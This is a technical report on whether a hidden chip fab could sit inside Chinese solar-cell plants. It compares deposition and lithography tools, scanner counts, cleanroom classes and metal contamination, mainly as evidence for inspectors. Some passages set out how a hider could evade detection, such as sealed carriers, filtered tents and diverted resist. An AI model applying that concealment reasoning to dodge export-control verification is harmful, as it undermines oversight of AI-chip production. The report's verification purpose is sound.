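平煤隆基's boron step takes 30 to 60 minutes. Adjusting the gas flow could not cut this to seconds, because a tube holding thousands of wafers cannot heat up and cool down that fast. Logic fabs shoot dopants into the wafer or grow silicon with dopants already in it, then heat each wafer for seconds or milliseconds.

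Solar furnaces also dope wafers less evenly than chip furnaces do. 平煤隆基 expects the electrical resistance of the doped layer to vary by up to 10% across a wafer. A solar cell averages out the differences over its whole area, but a chip's transistors must all switch at nearly the same voltage.

### Films and baths

LPCVD furnaces come closer to what a fab needs, and thin films alone do not separate the two industries. A 7-nanometer process also deposits a silicon film from silane, as a temporary gate that a later step replaces with metal. TaiyangNews' *Leadmicro Introduces LPCVD System For Tunnel Oxide & Polysilicon Deposition* describes a solar machine from the Chinese toolmaker Leadmicro that makes oxide films of 1 to 2.5 nm and silicon films of 90 to 300 nm, at 440 to 700 °C. Solar researchers can be more exact in the laboratory. *Monolithic Selenium/Silicon Tandem Solar Cells* (2023) reports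 an oxide of 1.4 ± 0.1 nm, grown in hot nitric acid, beneath about 200 nm of silicon.

Leadmicro's machine would still need rebuilding before it could coat chip wafers. It takes solar wafers 130 to 220 micrometers thick, while a 300 mm chip wafer is 775 micrometers thick. The tube's width is less of an obstacle, because a machine for 210 mm square wafers has to fit their 297 mm diagonal. With new wafer holders, the machine might deposit a few of the less demanding films. But logic fabs usually need film thickness to vary by no more than a percent or two, and it is hard to supply gas equally to thousands of closely packed wafers in one tube.

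This would help someone hiding a fab very little. A fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month needs only a few furnaces, and they are among the easier chip tools to buy in China. The Beijing company Naura, for example, makes horizontal furnaces for solar plants and vertical ones for chip fabs, which an inspector could tell apart from across a room.

Wet benches, the lines of chemical baths, are similar in the same limited way. The solar industry borrowed some of its chemistry from chip makers. *Solution-processed ZnO as the efficient passivation and electron selective layer* used the RCA clean, which engineers at the American company RCA developed for chips in the 1960s. But 大族激光 would only top up a texturing bath for 335 batches, or about 240,000 wafers, before replacing the liquid. Logic fabs do most critical cleaning one wafer at a time, under a spray of fresh chemicals. They also avoid sodium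 hydroxide near transistors, because sodium can drift into the insulating layers and change the voltage at which a transistor switches.

### Atomic layer deposition

ALD is the hardest shared tool to judge, because its precision comes largely from chemistry. TaiyangNews' *ALD Systems For Aluminum Oxide Deposition* explains that a solar machine doses the chamber alternately with trimethylaluminum and water vapor. Each dose reacts only with the available surface sites and then stops, even if gas remains. Each cycle of two doses adds about 0.1 nm, so the operator sets the thickness by counting cycles. A cheap machine can therefore make a very even film.

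Advanced chips depend on the same principle. Fabs use ALD to make the insulator beneath a transistor's gate, usually hafnium oxide about 2 nm thick. They also use it to make the thin sidewalls that help a fab without EUV print lines closer together than its scanner could alone. The reference hidden fab would need ALD machines for both.

Leadmicro sells ALD and PECVD machines for both semiconductor manufacturing and solar, which is one of their main uses, according to FinancialReports' *Jiangsu Leadmicro Nano Technology Co Ltd*. Xinhua's *Tackling Technologies, Researching New Products, Expanding Markets* (2026) lists it among seven companies at a briefing for investors in semiconductor equipment on the Shanghai exchange. 平煤隆基's plan includes five new ALD machines from Leadmicro. A Leadmicro invoice or a visit by its service engineers would therefore be quite normal at a solar plant.

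The names of machine types don't distinguish chip tools from solar tools either. TrendForce reports that AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, earned 506 million yuan in 2025 from thin-film tools, including LPCVD and ALD machines, up 224% in a year. Ordinary cell plants also list LPCVD and ALD machines in their equipment plans.

The machines are easier to distinguish. 大族激光 would run 59,000 wafers an hour through four ALD machines, or nearly 15,000 through each. Chip versions take one wafer or a small batch at a time. They usually have docking ports for sealed wafer carriers, and those that make gate insulators need a supply of a hafnium compound. 平煤隆基 lists a separate loading machine for every ALD machine and gives the model name of each, so an inspector could compare the nameplates with the plan. The manufacturer could also tell a verifier which version it had delivered.

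A solar ALD machine might be able to put a usable film on a chip wafer, but it would probably contaminate the wafer with too many particles and stray metals. Leadmicro's solar customers worry instead about film wrapping around to the wrong side of the wafer, which TaiyangNews names as one of the main obstacles that batch ALD faced.

| Machine | Could the solar version help make a logic wafer? | Would a solar plant explain the chip version? |
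|---|---|---|
| Diffusion furnace | Not for doping transistors | On an invoice, but not on sight |
| LPCVD furnace | Perhaps for a few films, after rebuilding | On an invoice, but not on sight |
| PECVD machine | Perhaps for thick insulating films, after rebuilding | On an invoice, but not on sight |
| ALD machine | Perhaps for some films, with a high risk of contamination | On an invoice, even one naming the maker |
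| Wet bench | For rough cleaning only | Partly, since both need acid pipes and drains |

### What a cell line lacks

Besides lithography tools, a logic fab needs several kinds of machine that are on neither cell plant's equipment list. One is the ion implanter. Its operator sets how deep the dopant atoms go by choosing their energy, and counts them by measuring the electric current they carry.

In the early 2010s the American companies Varian and Applied Materials offered an implanter for solar cells. Kingstone, a Shanghai company, later supplied implanters to the cell maker Jolywood, which used them in its early TOPCon production. Most manufacturers chose diffusion because it was cheaper. Kingstone has since moved into implanters for chips, so a new purchase from the company would be worth asking about, though an old solar invoice could be innocent.

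Plasma etchers are harder to explain as solar equipment. The baths in a cell line dissolve silicon sideways as well as downward, so they cannot cut a trench much narrower than it is deep. A plasma etcher drives ions straight down and can cut the narrow gaps between fins. Some older solar lines used plasma to clean the edges of stacked wafers or roughen their surfaces, but those machines did not have to follow a nanometer-scale pattern. TrendForce puts Chinese etcher makers' total market share at around 10%, in an industry that American and Japanese companies still dominate. A hider in China could therefore buy etchers at home, but from few suppliers.

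Chemical-mechanical polishing machines press a wafer against a rotating pad wet with slurry. Fabs use them repeatedly to flatten new layers before the next lithography step. Five machines on 大族激光's list have "polishing" in their names, but they are sodium hydroxide baths that smooth the rear of the cell. A verifier working from translated equipment lists could easily confuse the two.

A 7-nanometer chip also has about a dozen layers of copper wiring. For each layer, the fab etches trenches into an insulator, lines them with a barrier metal, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. A solar cell has a single layer of metal on one or both sides. Some solar companies plate copper contacts to use less silver, which could explain a plating bath but not the barrier-metal chambers or the polishers.

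Chip fabs need closer inspection than cell lines because finding a defect late wastes more work. A cell line can measure a finished cell soon after the wafer enters the line, and cameras find most cracks and broken contacts. A logic wafer takes about three months to process, so a fab has to search it between steps for defects tens of nanometers wide. The American company KLA dominates the market for these inspection machines.

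One or two unusual machines could belong to a research laboratory. Han's Laser (大族激光) planned to have 24 test instruments, including a scanning electron microscope and an ellipsometer, which measures film thickness with light. Chip fabs use both instruments. Many solar companies also run small pilot lines for new cell designs, but these lines don't need rows of implanters, plasma etchers and copper polishers for round wafers.

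### Seven wafers an hour

A 10 GW solar plant makes about 1.2 billion cells a year if each cell is rated at 8.2 watts, as in 大族激光's plan. Even running nonstop, it has to make nearly 140,000 an hour. The reference hidden fab starts 5,000 wafers a month, or about seven an hour, so the solar plant handles 20,000 times as many.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a chip wafer goes through far more steps. Even if each chip wafer made 1,000 passes through a machine, all the machines in the hidden fab together would process about 6,850 wafers an hour, counting every pass. Leadmicro's solar LPCVD machine alone averages 8,482 wafers an hour, according to TaiyangNews.

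Spare solar capacity is thus of almost no use to a hidden fab. In about 20 minutes, one of 大族激光's ALD machines could coat as many wafers as the fab starts in a month. The fab lacks precision and variety, which more solar machines would not provide.

The same numbers make chip tools hard to explain in a cell line. A machine that processes 100 wafers an hour is reasonably fast for many steps in a fab, but 大族激光 would need about 590 such machines to do a single step on all its wafers. A solar cell sells for well under a dollar, which is too little to cover the cost of that many machines. An inspector could expose most chip tools without recognizing every model by asking how many wafers a machine handles in an hour and comparing the answer with the plant's output.

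## Printed lines and fine lithography

A cell line prints one kind of pattern on its wafers, a grid of silver lines that carries current out of the cell. Metal blocks sunlight, so the lines are thin and the rest of the surface is left open. A logic fab prints dozens of patterns on top of one another, with lines hundreds of times narrower. The lithography scanners that do this are probably the hardest machines for a hider to obtain, and the hardest to explain in a solar factory.

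### How a solar cell gets its contacts

A solar screen printer works on the same principle as a T-shirt printer. The screen is a fine steel-wire mesh covered by a film with slots where the lines should go. A blade pushes silver paste through the slots onto the wafer. Most of the lines are thin "fingers", which collect current from all over the cell and carry it to a few thicker lines called busbars. During firing, the paste etches through the silicon nitride coating to reach the silicon.

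ITRPV puts the usual finger width at 20 micrometers in 2025, down from 25 the year before, and projects about 10 within a decade. Narrower fingers shade less of the cell and use less silver. TaiyangNews' *Laser Transfer Printing Advances Fine-Line Metallization* reports slightly narrower fingers for current screen printing, at 15 to 19 micrometers. They are printed through slots of 8 to 11 micrometers and end up wider because the paste spreads as it lands.

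Stencils, which replace the woven mesh with a thin metal sheet, can print narrower lines. According to TaiyangNews' *Narrower Fingers, Lower Silver*, the paste supplier Solamet has made fingers 9 micrometers wide and 7 high. In laser transfer printing, a laser knocks paste out of fine trenches onto the wafer. This method still leaves some breaks of 50 micrometers in the fingers, which TaiyangNews describes as hard to see. About 1,250 of the most closely spaced wires in a 7-nanometer chip would fit side by side in one such break.

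The printer also has to line up its patterns. Cell makers print the fingers and busbars in separate steps, and on some cells the fingers must land on the laser-doped strips. ITRPV predicts that cell makers will need alignment to within 5 micrometers, so today's tolerance is looser.

Lasers help make some of the contacts. PERC cells, the type that TOPCon replaced, have an insulating layer on the rear that ordinary aluminum paste cannot penetrate, so a laser first burns openings in it, typically a few tens of micrometers wide. PERC had only about 14% of the market in 2025, by ITRPV's count. TOPCon lines commonly scan the printed cell with a laser while a voltage drives current through the contacts. This improves the bond between silver and silicon but creates no new pattern.

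### How a scanner prints a chip layer

Chip lithography is closer to photography. A machine called a track spins a film of light-sensitive resist, roughly 100 nanometers thick, onto the wafer and bakes it. A scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a quartz plate that carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size. A lens shrinks the image onto the resist. The scanner exposes a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 mm, then moves the wafer and exposes the next one until it has covered the wafer. An 800 mm² die from the reference hidden fab would nearly fill a rectangle of the maximum size.

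The light changes the resist chemically, so that the developer removes only the exposed parts before etching.

The narrowest line that a scanner can print is approximately

CD = k₁ λ / NA

where CD, the critical dimension, is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps, and λ is the wavelength of the light. The factor k₁ depends on the resist, the mask and the way the light strikes the mask. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. It equals n sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer.

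In air n is 1, so NA has to stay below 1. An immersion scanner puts water there instead, with an n of 1.44, and reaches an NA of 1.35. For light of 193 nm and a k₁ of 0.28,

CD = 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

A 20-micrometer solar finger is 500 times as wide as a 40 nm line. A dry DUV scanner with an NA of 0.93 can resolve about 58 nm at the same k₁. Fabs use dry scanners for their coarser layers.

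Even 40 nm is too coarse for the reference hidden fab. Lines and gaps of 40 nm repeat every 80 nm, while a 7-nanometer-class chip has fins about 30 nm apart and its tightest wires about 40 nm apart. Chipmakers without EUV reach these spacings with multiple patterning. In one version, the scanner prints temporary ridges 80 nm apart, and an ALD machine coats them evenly. An etcher removes the coating from the flat surfaces, and then the ridges. The coating on the ridges' sides remains, leaving two lines, 40 nm apart, for every ridge. Doing this twice, starting from ridges 120 nm apart, gives lines 30 nm apart. The fab needs further exposures to cut the lines to length.

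Each exposure also has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer, and engineers call the alignment error "overlay". DUV scanners keep overlay to a few nanometers while moving the wafer at high speed, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to the US Congress on chip-making equipment. That is more than a thousand times tighter than the 5 micrometers that solar companies are working toward.

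### Resist and lasers in solar factories

Some solar companies use photolithography, and many use lasers to draw patterns, but solar plants don't need scanners. Verifiers need to know about these uses because an inspector could mistake them for chipmaking, or someone hiding chip fabrication could cite them as an excuse.

Photolithography is common in the laboratory. The University of New South Wales held the efficiency record for silicon cells through most of the 1990s and 2000s with small cells that needed several photolithography steps each. The usual machine for such work is a mask aligner, which shines ultraviolet light through a mask on or just above the wafer, with no lens to shrink the image. Its resolution is roughly √(λg), where g is the gap between mask and wafer. With light of 365 nm and a gap of 20 micrometers,

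√(0.365 × 20) micrometers ≈ 2.7 micrometers

which is very fine for a solar cell but nearly 70 times coarser than an immersion scanner's limit.

Manufacturers have rarely kept photolithography when moving to mass production. The American company SunPower used it in the early 1990s to make back-contact cells for Honda's solar race car. When SunPower began mass production about a decade later, it printed its masks instead, because photolithography cost too much.

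Copper plating is a harder case because it can involve resist on the production line. In one process, a sputtering machine covers the cell with a thin layer of metal, and another machine coats that with resist. A direct imaging machine draws the grid on the resist with a laser, without a mask. After development, a bath fills the open lines with copper, and chemicals remove the resist and then the metal layer it covered. The finished lines are usually 10 to 20 micrometers wide. Circuit board makers use similar imaging machines.

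ITRPV puts plating's market share in single digits now and in double digits no earlier than 2036. Resist must have an even smaller share, because some plating lines use printed masks or laser-cut openings instead.

Back-contact cells need the most elaborate patterns in the industry because the positive and negative contacts are both on the rear. Manufacturers mostly use lasers to make these patterns, as in the conversion planned in Henan. A laser burns away a protective film in stripes, and a chemical bath then etches the exposed silicon. The stripes are generally hundreds of micrometers wide, with gaps of tens of micrometers between them.

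The optics of these lasers limit them to coarse features. The machine uses a single lens with a long focal length and an NA of only about 0.02 so that it can sweep its beam across a whole wafer quickly. At that NA, a green beam of 532 nm focuses to a spot about 2λ/(π × NA) ≈ 17 micrometers across. A lens with a higher NA could make a smaller spot, but it would cover less of the wafer at a time.

Such lasers are becoming more common. Slides by Kaizuka (2026) for the International Energy Agency's solar program put back-contact capacity at 70 GW a year at the end of 2025. TOPCon capacity was 988 GW and heterojunction capacity was between 100 and 150 GW, so back-contact lines made up about 6% of the three together. ITRPV forecasts that back-contact cells will reach up to 28% of the market within a decade.

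| Method | Typical feature size | Use in production |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-printed fingers | 15–20 micrometers | Nearly all cells |
| Stencil-printed fingers | About 9 micrometers at best | Starting to spread |
| Laser patterning of back-contact cells | Tens to hundreds of micrometers | Normal on back-contact lines |
| Resist masks for copper plating | 10–20 micrometers | A few percent of cells at most |
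| Photolithography with a mask aligner | A few micrometers | Almost entirely in laboratories |
| Immersion scanner | 40 nanometers | None in solar plants |

A copper-plating line could therefore explain drums of developer, a machine listed as an "exposure tool", and yellow lighting, which keeps blue and ultraviolet light from spoiling the resist. It could not explain an immersion scanner, because a scanner's image is sharp over a depth of only about 100 nanometers and the pyramids on the front of a solar cell are at least ten times as high.

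Like most chip tools, scanners are far too slow for a cell line, and they are much more expensive. An immersion scanner costs roughly $80 million, so two would cost about as much as the whole plant Han's Laser planned in Zhangjiagang.

### How many scanners the hidden fab needs

The reference hidden fab would need only a handful of scanners. Suppose that each wafer needs 60 exposures, a plausible round number for a 7-nanometer-class chip made without EUV, and count one pass of the whole wafer through a scanner as one exposure. Suppose also that a scanner handles 250 wafers an hour and is available 70% of the time. With 730 hours in a month, the number of scanners is

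(5,000 × 60) ÷ (250 × 0.7 × 730) = 300,000 ÷ 127,750 ≈ 2.3

so the fab needs at least three. With slower scanners that process 150 wafers an hour and are available 60% of the time, the answer rises to five. Moving the coarser layers to dry scanners would take some of the load off the immersion machines, but the fab would then need one or two dry scanners as well. The operators would also want a spare, since a single breakdown could halt much of the production. A realistic total is perhaps four to eight machines.

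The scanners and their tracks would be almost impossible to detect from outside. Each pair takes up roughly 50 square meters, so eight pairs need about 400 square meters plus room for maintenance, while a large cell plant can cover tens of thousands of square meters. Scanners need a floor with very little vibration, but the floor isn't visible in satellite images. The images might show the trucks that deliver the machines, but these would look like any other freight arriving at a busy factory.

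An inspector inside a solar plant would find almost no innocent explanation for a room containing an immersion scanner. The scanner is distinctive: it is as big as a small truck, joined to a track, and fed with 300 mm wafers in sealed carriers. Engineers need weeks to dismantle and move one, and often months to get it working properly again, so a hider with a few days' warning could lock the room but probably not empty it. For this part of the fab, a verifier therefore gains far more from the right to enter the building than from better satellite images.

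### Imported scanners

China already has far more suitable scanners than the hidden fab would need. McGuire reports that it bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, 70% of the immersion machines the company sold that year, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) estimate that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, and say it can still import one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di. Four scanners would be 2% of the 180, so a verifier who had located 98% of the machines might still have missed enough to equip a hidden fab.

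Scanners are still much easier to count than silicon. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, according to Low and colleagues, so one company's delivery records would cover almost every immersion machine China has imported. An inspector could take those records to the declared fabs and ask to see each machine. If a fab claimed to have scrapped one, the inspector could ask for the remains.

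The machines also need regular service. McGuire says that foreign toolmakers keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help. His argument for tighter controls depends on this claim. If he is right, anyone who secretly moved a scanner to a solar plant would have to maintain it without ASML or let the company's engineers see where it was.

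The United States may cut off this supply. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, which could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. The Dutch government objects, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China and that its chief financial officer argues the law would speed up Chinese development of rival machines.

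A ban on servicing scanners in China could help or hurt a verifier. It would make the scanners, including any hidden ones, harder to keep running. But ASML's engineers would no longer see which machines were still in place, and Chinese engineers would have a strong reason to learn to maintain them on their own.

### Chinese scanners

Scanners made in China would not appear in ASML's records. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, named the maker of the first Chinese immersion scanners as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has no website. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The report said deliveries were still to come, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)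 reported that the first five had been delivered and were being tested for 28-nanometer production. Eight months earlier, McGuire had estimated that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than 90 nanometers.

The new machines are probably not good enough for the hidden fab yet. Reuters' source said they need more testing and remain far behind ASML's, according to The Straits Times. Chipmakers can print most layers of a 28-nanometer chip with one exposure, so the tests don't show that the machines can hold the tighter overlay that 7-nanometer patterning requires.

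Forecasts of when they will do so vary widely. A month before the July reports, Low and colleagues expected Chinese immersion scanners to enter large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometer chips in the mid-2030s. They also cite Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who predicted fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner that can make 7-nanometer chips.

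A secret fab might be able to use these machines well before a commercial one could, because a state that wanted AI chips badly enough could accept slow scanners, frequent breakdowns and a low yield. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, contrasts China's five machines a year with ASML's 130, but five would meet the hidden fab's minimum if they were good enough. Once Chinese scanners can make 7-nanometer chips, a verifier will have to count them as they leave the factory, because no foreign supplier will have a list of them.

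Even a Chinese scanner would depend on foreign resist for now. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to James. Making 300,000 exposures a month would take about 600 liters of resist, at about 2 milliliters per coat. A known fab could divert that much, as it could divert wafers, but resist is harder to stockpile because it usually keeps for less than a year. A verifier who compared each declared fab's resist deliveries with its output might notice a steady excess.

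### The EUV prototype

The reference hidden fab does not use EUV, so China's progress on EUV matters less here. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, and The Straits Times described it in July 2026 as still years from production. It had produced no chips by August, according to James's review of Chinese toolmakers' plans.

In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source, one of the hardest parts of an EUV lithography machine, and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that mass production is three to five years away. The prototype produces 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines produce several hundred, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour.

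*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks that China's announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States to relax its export controls. He also says that China announced a 193 nm scanner some years ago, but that he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. Low and colleagues expect commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s.

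China's first working EUV machines would be an odd choice for a solar plant. McGuire notes that an ASML EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship. China's first few would need constant attention from the engineers who built them, which is easier to arrange at a known chip plant than at a secret one.

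## Clean air and metal contamination

A hider with enough scanners would still need somewhere clean to run them. Solar cell plants filter their air, but usually to a looser standard than logic fabs, and their lines use metals that can ruin transistors. These differences make it very hard to process chips in the same room as solar cells, but they matter much less if the fab has its own sealed hall on the same site.

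### Air in solar plants and fabs

Engineers grade clean air by counting the particles in it. The international standard, ISO 14644-1, has nine classes, from class 1, the cleanest, to class 9, which is about as clean as ordinary room air. For class N, the limit is approximately

C = 10^N × (0.1/s)^2.08

where C is the number of particles per cubic meter that measure s micrometers or more. Each class therefore allows ten times as many particles as the one before it. MKS's *Cleanroom Ultra-clean Air Delivery* lists the limits together with the names from an older American standard, which many engineers still use.

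| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 micrometers or more, per cubic meter | Particles of 0.5 micrometers or more, per cubic meter | Older US name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 | Class 1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 352 | Class 10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 | Class 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 | Class 1,000 |
| 7 | – | 352,000 | Class 10,000 |
| 8 | – | 3,520,000 | Class 100,000 |
| 9 | – | 35,200,000 | Room air |

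Solar factories need ISO 6 to ISO 8 cleanrooms, both for making components and for assembling panels, according to *A look at solar manufacturing cleanrooms in the US* (Hodess, 2025). Gale reported that around 2007, conventional cell makers rarely had formal cleanrooms and relied on cleaning routines instead. The American equipment company Spire had started to recommend ISO 8 rooms after several of its customers had trouble with construction dust. The dust traveled through ducts from other parts of the building, and metals in it could cut cell efficiency from 14% to 13%.

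Ingot halls usually have the loosest control, because the crystal grows inside a sealed furnace and workers can wash the wafers after sawing. But a German plant that started production in 2009 had a clean area for melting silicon, according to *New production plant of the German solarly AG*.

Logic fabs generally have cleaner air than solar cell plants, but the ranges overlap, so part of a chip plant can have air only as clean as a solar cell plant's. *Inside the cleanroom*, by the Belgian chip research institute imec, describes ISO 5 as common in chipmaking and 10,000 times cleaner than typical city air. Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Design Guidelines* (2023), written for a research and pilot-production fab, allow anything from ISO 4 to ISO 8, depending on the process and the machine.

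Chinese building codes for the two industries also overlap. The *Code for design of crystal silicon solar cell plant* (2011), from China's Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development, and its counterpart for chip plants, the *Code for design of silicon integrated circuits wafer fab* (2012), cite the same two cleanroom standards, a general one and the ministry's *Code for Design of Electronic Industry Clean Room* (2008), which has an appendix of cleanliness classes for different electronic products. The solar code also has sections on cleaning the air and on cleaning people and materials as they enter. A verifier reading a solar company's building plans should therefore expect to find a cleanroom, and should check which class the designer specified for each room.

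### What a particle does to a chip

A dust particle 0.5 micrometers across shades about one part in 200 billion of a 210 mm solar cell. It can do more damage if it leaves a hole in a coating or contains metal, but the rest of the cell keeps working. On a 7-nanometer-class chip, the same particle would cover about a dozen of the most closely spaced wires. It could block the scanner's light or keep an etcher from cutting the gaps between the wires. Even a 20-nanometer particle can join two wires, and the ISO classes do not cover particles that small.

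One such fault can ruin a die. The simplest formula for the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of a die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. AD is then the average number of fatal defects per die. If defects fall at random, e^(−AD) is the probability that a die has none.

The dies from the reference hidden fab have an area of 800 mm², or 8 cm². With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimeter,

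Y = e^(−8 × 0.1) = e^(−0.8) ≈ 45%

and with 1 per square centimeter,

Y = e^(−8 × 1) = e^(−8) ≈ 0.03%

Of 3.9 million dies a year, about 1.75 million would work in the first case and about 1,300 in the second. The yields of 20% and 80% assumed earlier correspond to about 0.2 and 0.03 defects per square centimeter.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and AI processors usually have spare cores that can replace faulty ones. A hider could also make smaller dies. With 1 defect per square centimeter, 37% of 100 mm² dies would work. Each wafer would then yield about as much working silicon as a wafer with 800 mm² dies and a tenth as many defects. But each AI chip would need about eight times as many dies, and joining them would take more advanced packaging, which a solar plant cannot supply.

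A rough calculation shows how quickly an uncovered wafer would get dirty in solar-plant air. A particle 0.5 micrometers across with the density of water sinks through still air at about 0.001 cm per second. Air at the ISO 8 limit contains 3.52 particles of at least this size per cubic centimeter, so in an hour the number landing on each square centimeter is about

3.52 × 0.001 × 3,600 ≈ 13

At the ISO 5 limit, the number of particles is a thousand times lower, but it would still reach about 28 per square centimeter over the three months a wafer spends in an advanced line. Repeated washing would remove many of these particles, and some would land where they do no harm, but neither class is clean enough for wafers left in the open for long.

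### Sealed carriers

Modern fabs therefore move 300 mm wafers in sealed plastic carriers, which usually hold 25 wafers each, instead of relying on the air in the room. An overhead track takes a carrier to a machine, where it docks at a port. The port opens the carrier's door into a small enclosure with its own fans and filters, and a robot inside moves the wafers into the machine. The Chinese electronics code calls this kind of enclosure a "minienvironment", a space that isolates the product from staff and pollutants.

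With the wafers protected in this way, a fab can often relax the surrounding room to about ISO 6, which is within the solar range. Arizona State University says that minienvironments of different classes can share one open hall. Most of the remaining defects in a modern fab come from the process machines, for example when flakes of old film fall from a chamber wall.

Chipmaking does not strictly require a cleanroom. Engineers have made working chips in an ordinary room with Japan's Minimal Fab, a set of machines about 30 cm wide. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, developed it with Japanese companies. Each machine handles a single half-inch wafer, and small sealed cases protect the wafers between machines.

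The Minimal Fab is still very far from being a hidden source of AI chips. Its patterns are typically hundreds of nanometers wide or more, and its wafer is too small to hold one 800 mm² die. Matching the wafer area of the reference hidden fab would take about 2.9 million of these wafers a month.

Sealed carriers make a room's ISO class a less reliable test for a hidden fab. A solar plant whose air measures ISO 6 could still contain a working fab. A room at ISO 3 or 4 would need an explanation, because no solar process needs air that clean. But someone hiding a fab would have to solve three problems that the carriers don't solve.

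Maintenance exposes the clean interior of the machines to the room, because technicians regularly have to open them to replace worn parts and clean the chambers. People are the main source of particles in most cleanrooms, according to MKS, which estimates that someone walking slowly in ordinary clothes sheds 5 million particles of 0.3 micrometers or more per minute. Diluting that many to the ISO 5 limit takes about 490 cubic meters of clean air every minute. Cleanroom suits hold back most of the particles, and someone hiding chip production could also put a filtered tent around each open machine. Repairs would take longer, but a state that cared little about cost could accept that.

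Lithography also needs tighter control of room conditions than most steps. Arizona State University recommends separate bays for it even where the rest of the fab is one open hall, because many of the machines have strict requirements for temperature, humidity and vibration. Warming a 300 mm silicon wafer by 0.01 °C makes it about 8 nanometers wider, which is more than a scanner's usual overlay error. Scanners closely regulate their own internal temperature, but they work best in stable room conditions. The hidden fab has only four to eight scanners, so this bay could be small.

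The third problem is gases, which pass through particle filters. *Clean Spaces*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, includes molecular and gaseous contaminants among those a cleanroom designer may have to control. Ammonia is a well-known example. The resists used with DUV scanners depend on a small amount of acid that forms where the light strikes, and a few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralize enough of that acid to distort the lines.

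A nearby solar cell plant makes it harder to keep a chip cleanroom's air clean, because the plant uses so much ammonia and hydrofluoric acid. Hydrofluoric acid vapor can attack the glass fibers in common air filters and release boron, which would dope the wafers. China's electronics code advises designers to keep cleanrooms far from workshops that give off a lot of dust or harmful gas. Where that is impossible, it advises putting the cleanroom where the wind least often carries the pollution.

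Gases do not make a solar site unusable for chip fabrication. City air often contains several parts per billion of ammonia, so nearly every advanced fab already needs chemical filters, typically with activated carbon, for its lithography bay. Chip fabs also use ammonia and hydrofluoric acid, so their designers already have to keep exhaust away from the fresh-air intakes. Someone hiding a fab at a solar site would need more chemical filters and would have to change them more often.

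### Metals from the solar line

Metal atoms harm both solar cells and chips because they create places in the silicon where charges get trapped. A solar line contains several of the metals that a logic fab tries hardest to keep away from its transistors.

| Metal | Main sources in solar manufacturing | Effect on a transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | Contact paste | Traps charges in the silicon |
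| Aluminum | Contact paste | Acts as an unwanted dopant |
| Copper | Plating baths, wiring in modules | Spreads quickly through silicon and causes leaks |
| Iron | Steel machinery, saw wire, printing screens | Traps charges and weakens insulators |
| Sodium | Sodium hydroxide baths, module glass | Drifts through insulators and changes the switching voltage |

Makers of advanced chips typically want fewer than about 10¹⁰ atoms of each harmful metal per square centimeter of wafer surface. A silicon surface has about 7 × 10¹⁴ atoms per square centimeter, so that limit allows roughly one metal atom for every 70,000 silicon atoms. Limits for solar wafers vary with the metal and the process, but a rough estimate is that they are ten to a hundred times higher.

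For iron inside the wafer, we can estimate what a solar cell tolerates from the time that charges survive before the iron captures them. This lifetime is about

τ = 1/(σvN)

where σ is the effective target area of one iron atom, v is the speed of the charges and N is the number of iron atoms per unit of volume. In the n-type silicon of a TOPCon cell, σ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² and v about 1.6 × 10⁷ cm per second. With 10¹² iron atoms per cubic centimeter,

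τ = 1 ÷ (7 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 1.6 × 10⁷ × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0009 seconds

which is close to the lifetime of a millisecond or more that such cells need. The chip-wafer limit of about 10¹⁰ is a hundred times stricter. Some solar steps also draw iron out of the wafer. When phosphorus enters the rear of a TOPCon cell, for example, the doped layer collects iron from the silicon beneath it, so the cell can survive a dirtier start than this calculation suggests.

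Sodium's effect on the switching voltage can also be estimated. If the insulator beneath a transistor's gate is electrically equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide, its capacitance is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ farads per square centimeter. With 10¹² ions per square centimeter next to the silicon, the switching voltage changes by

(1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 10¹²) ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.046 volts

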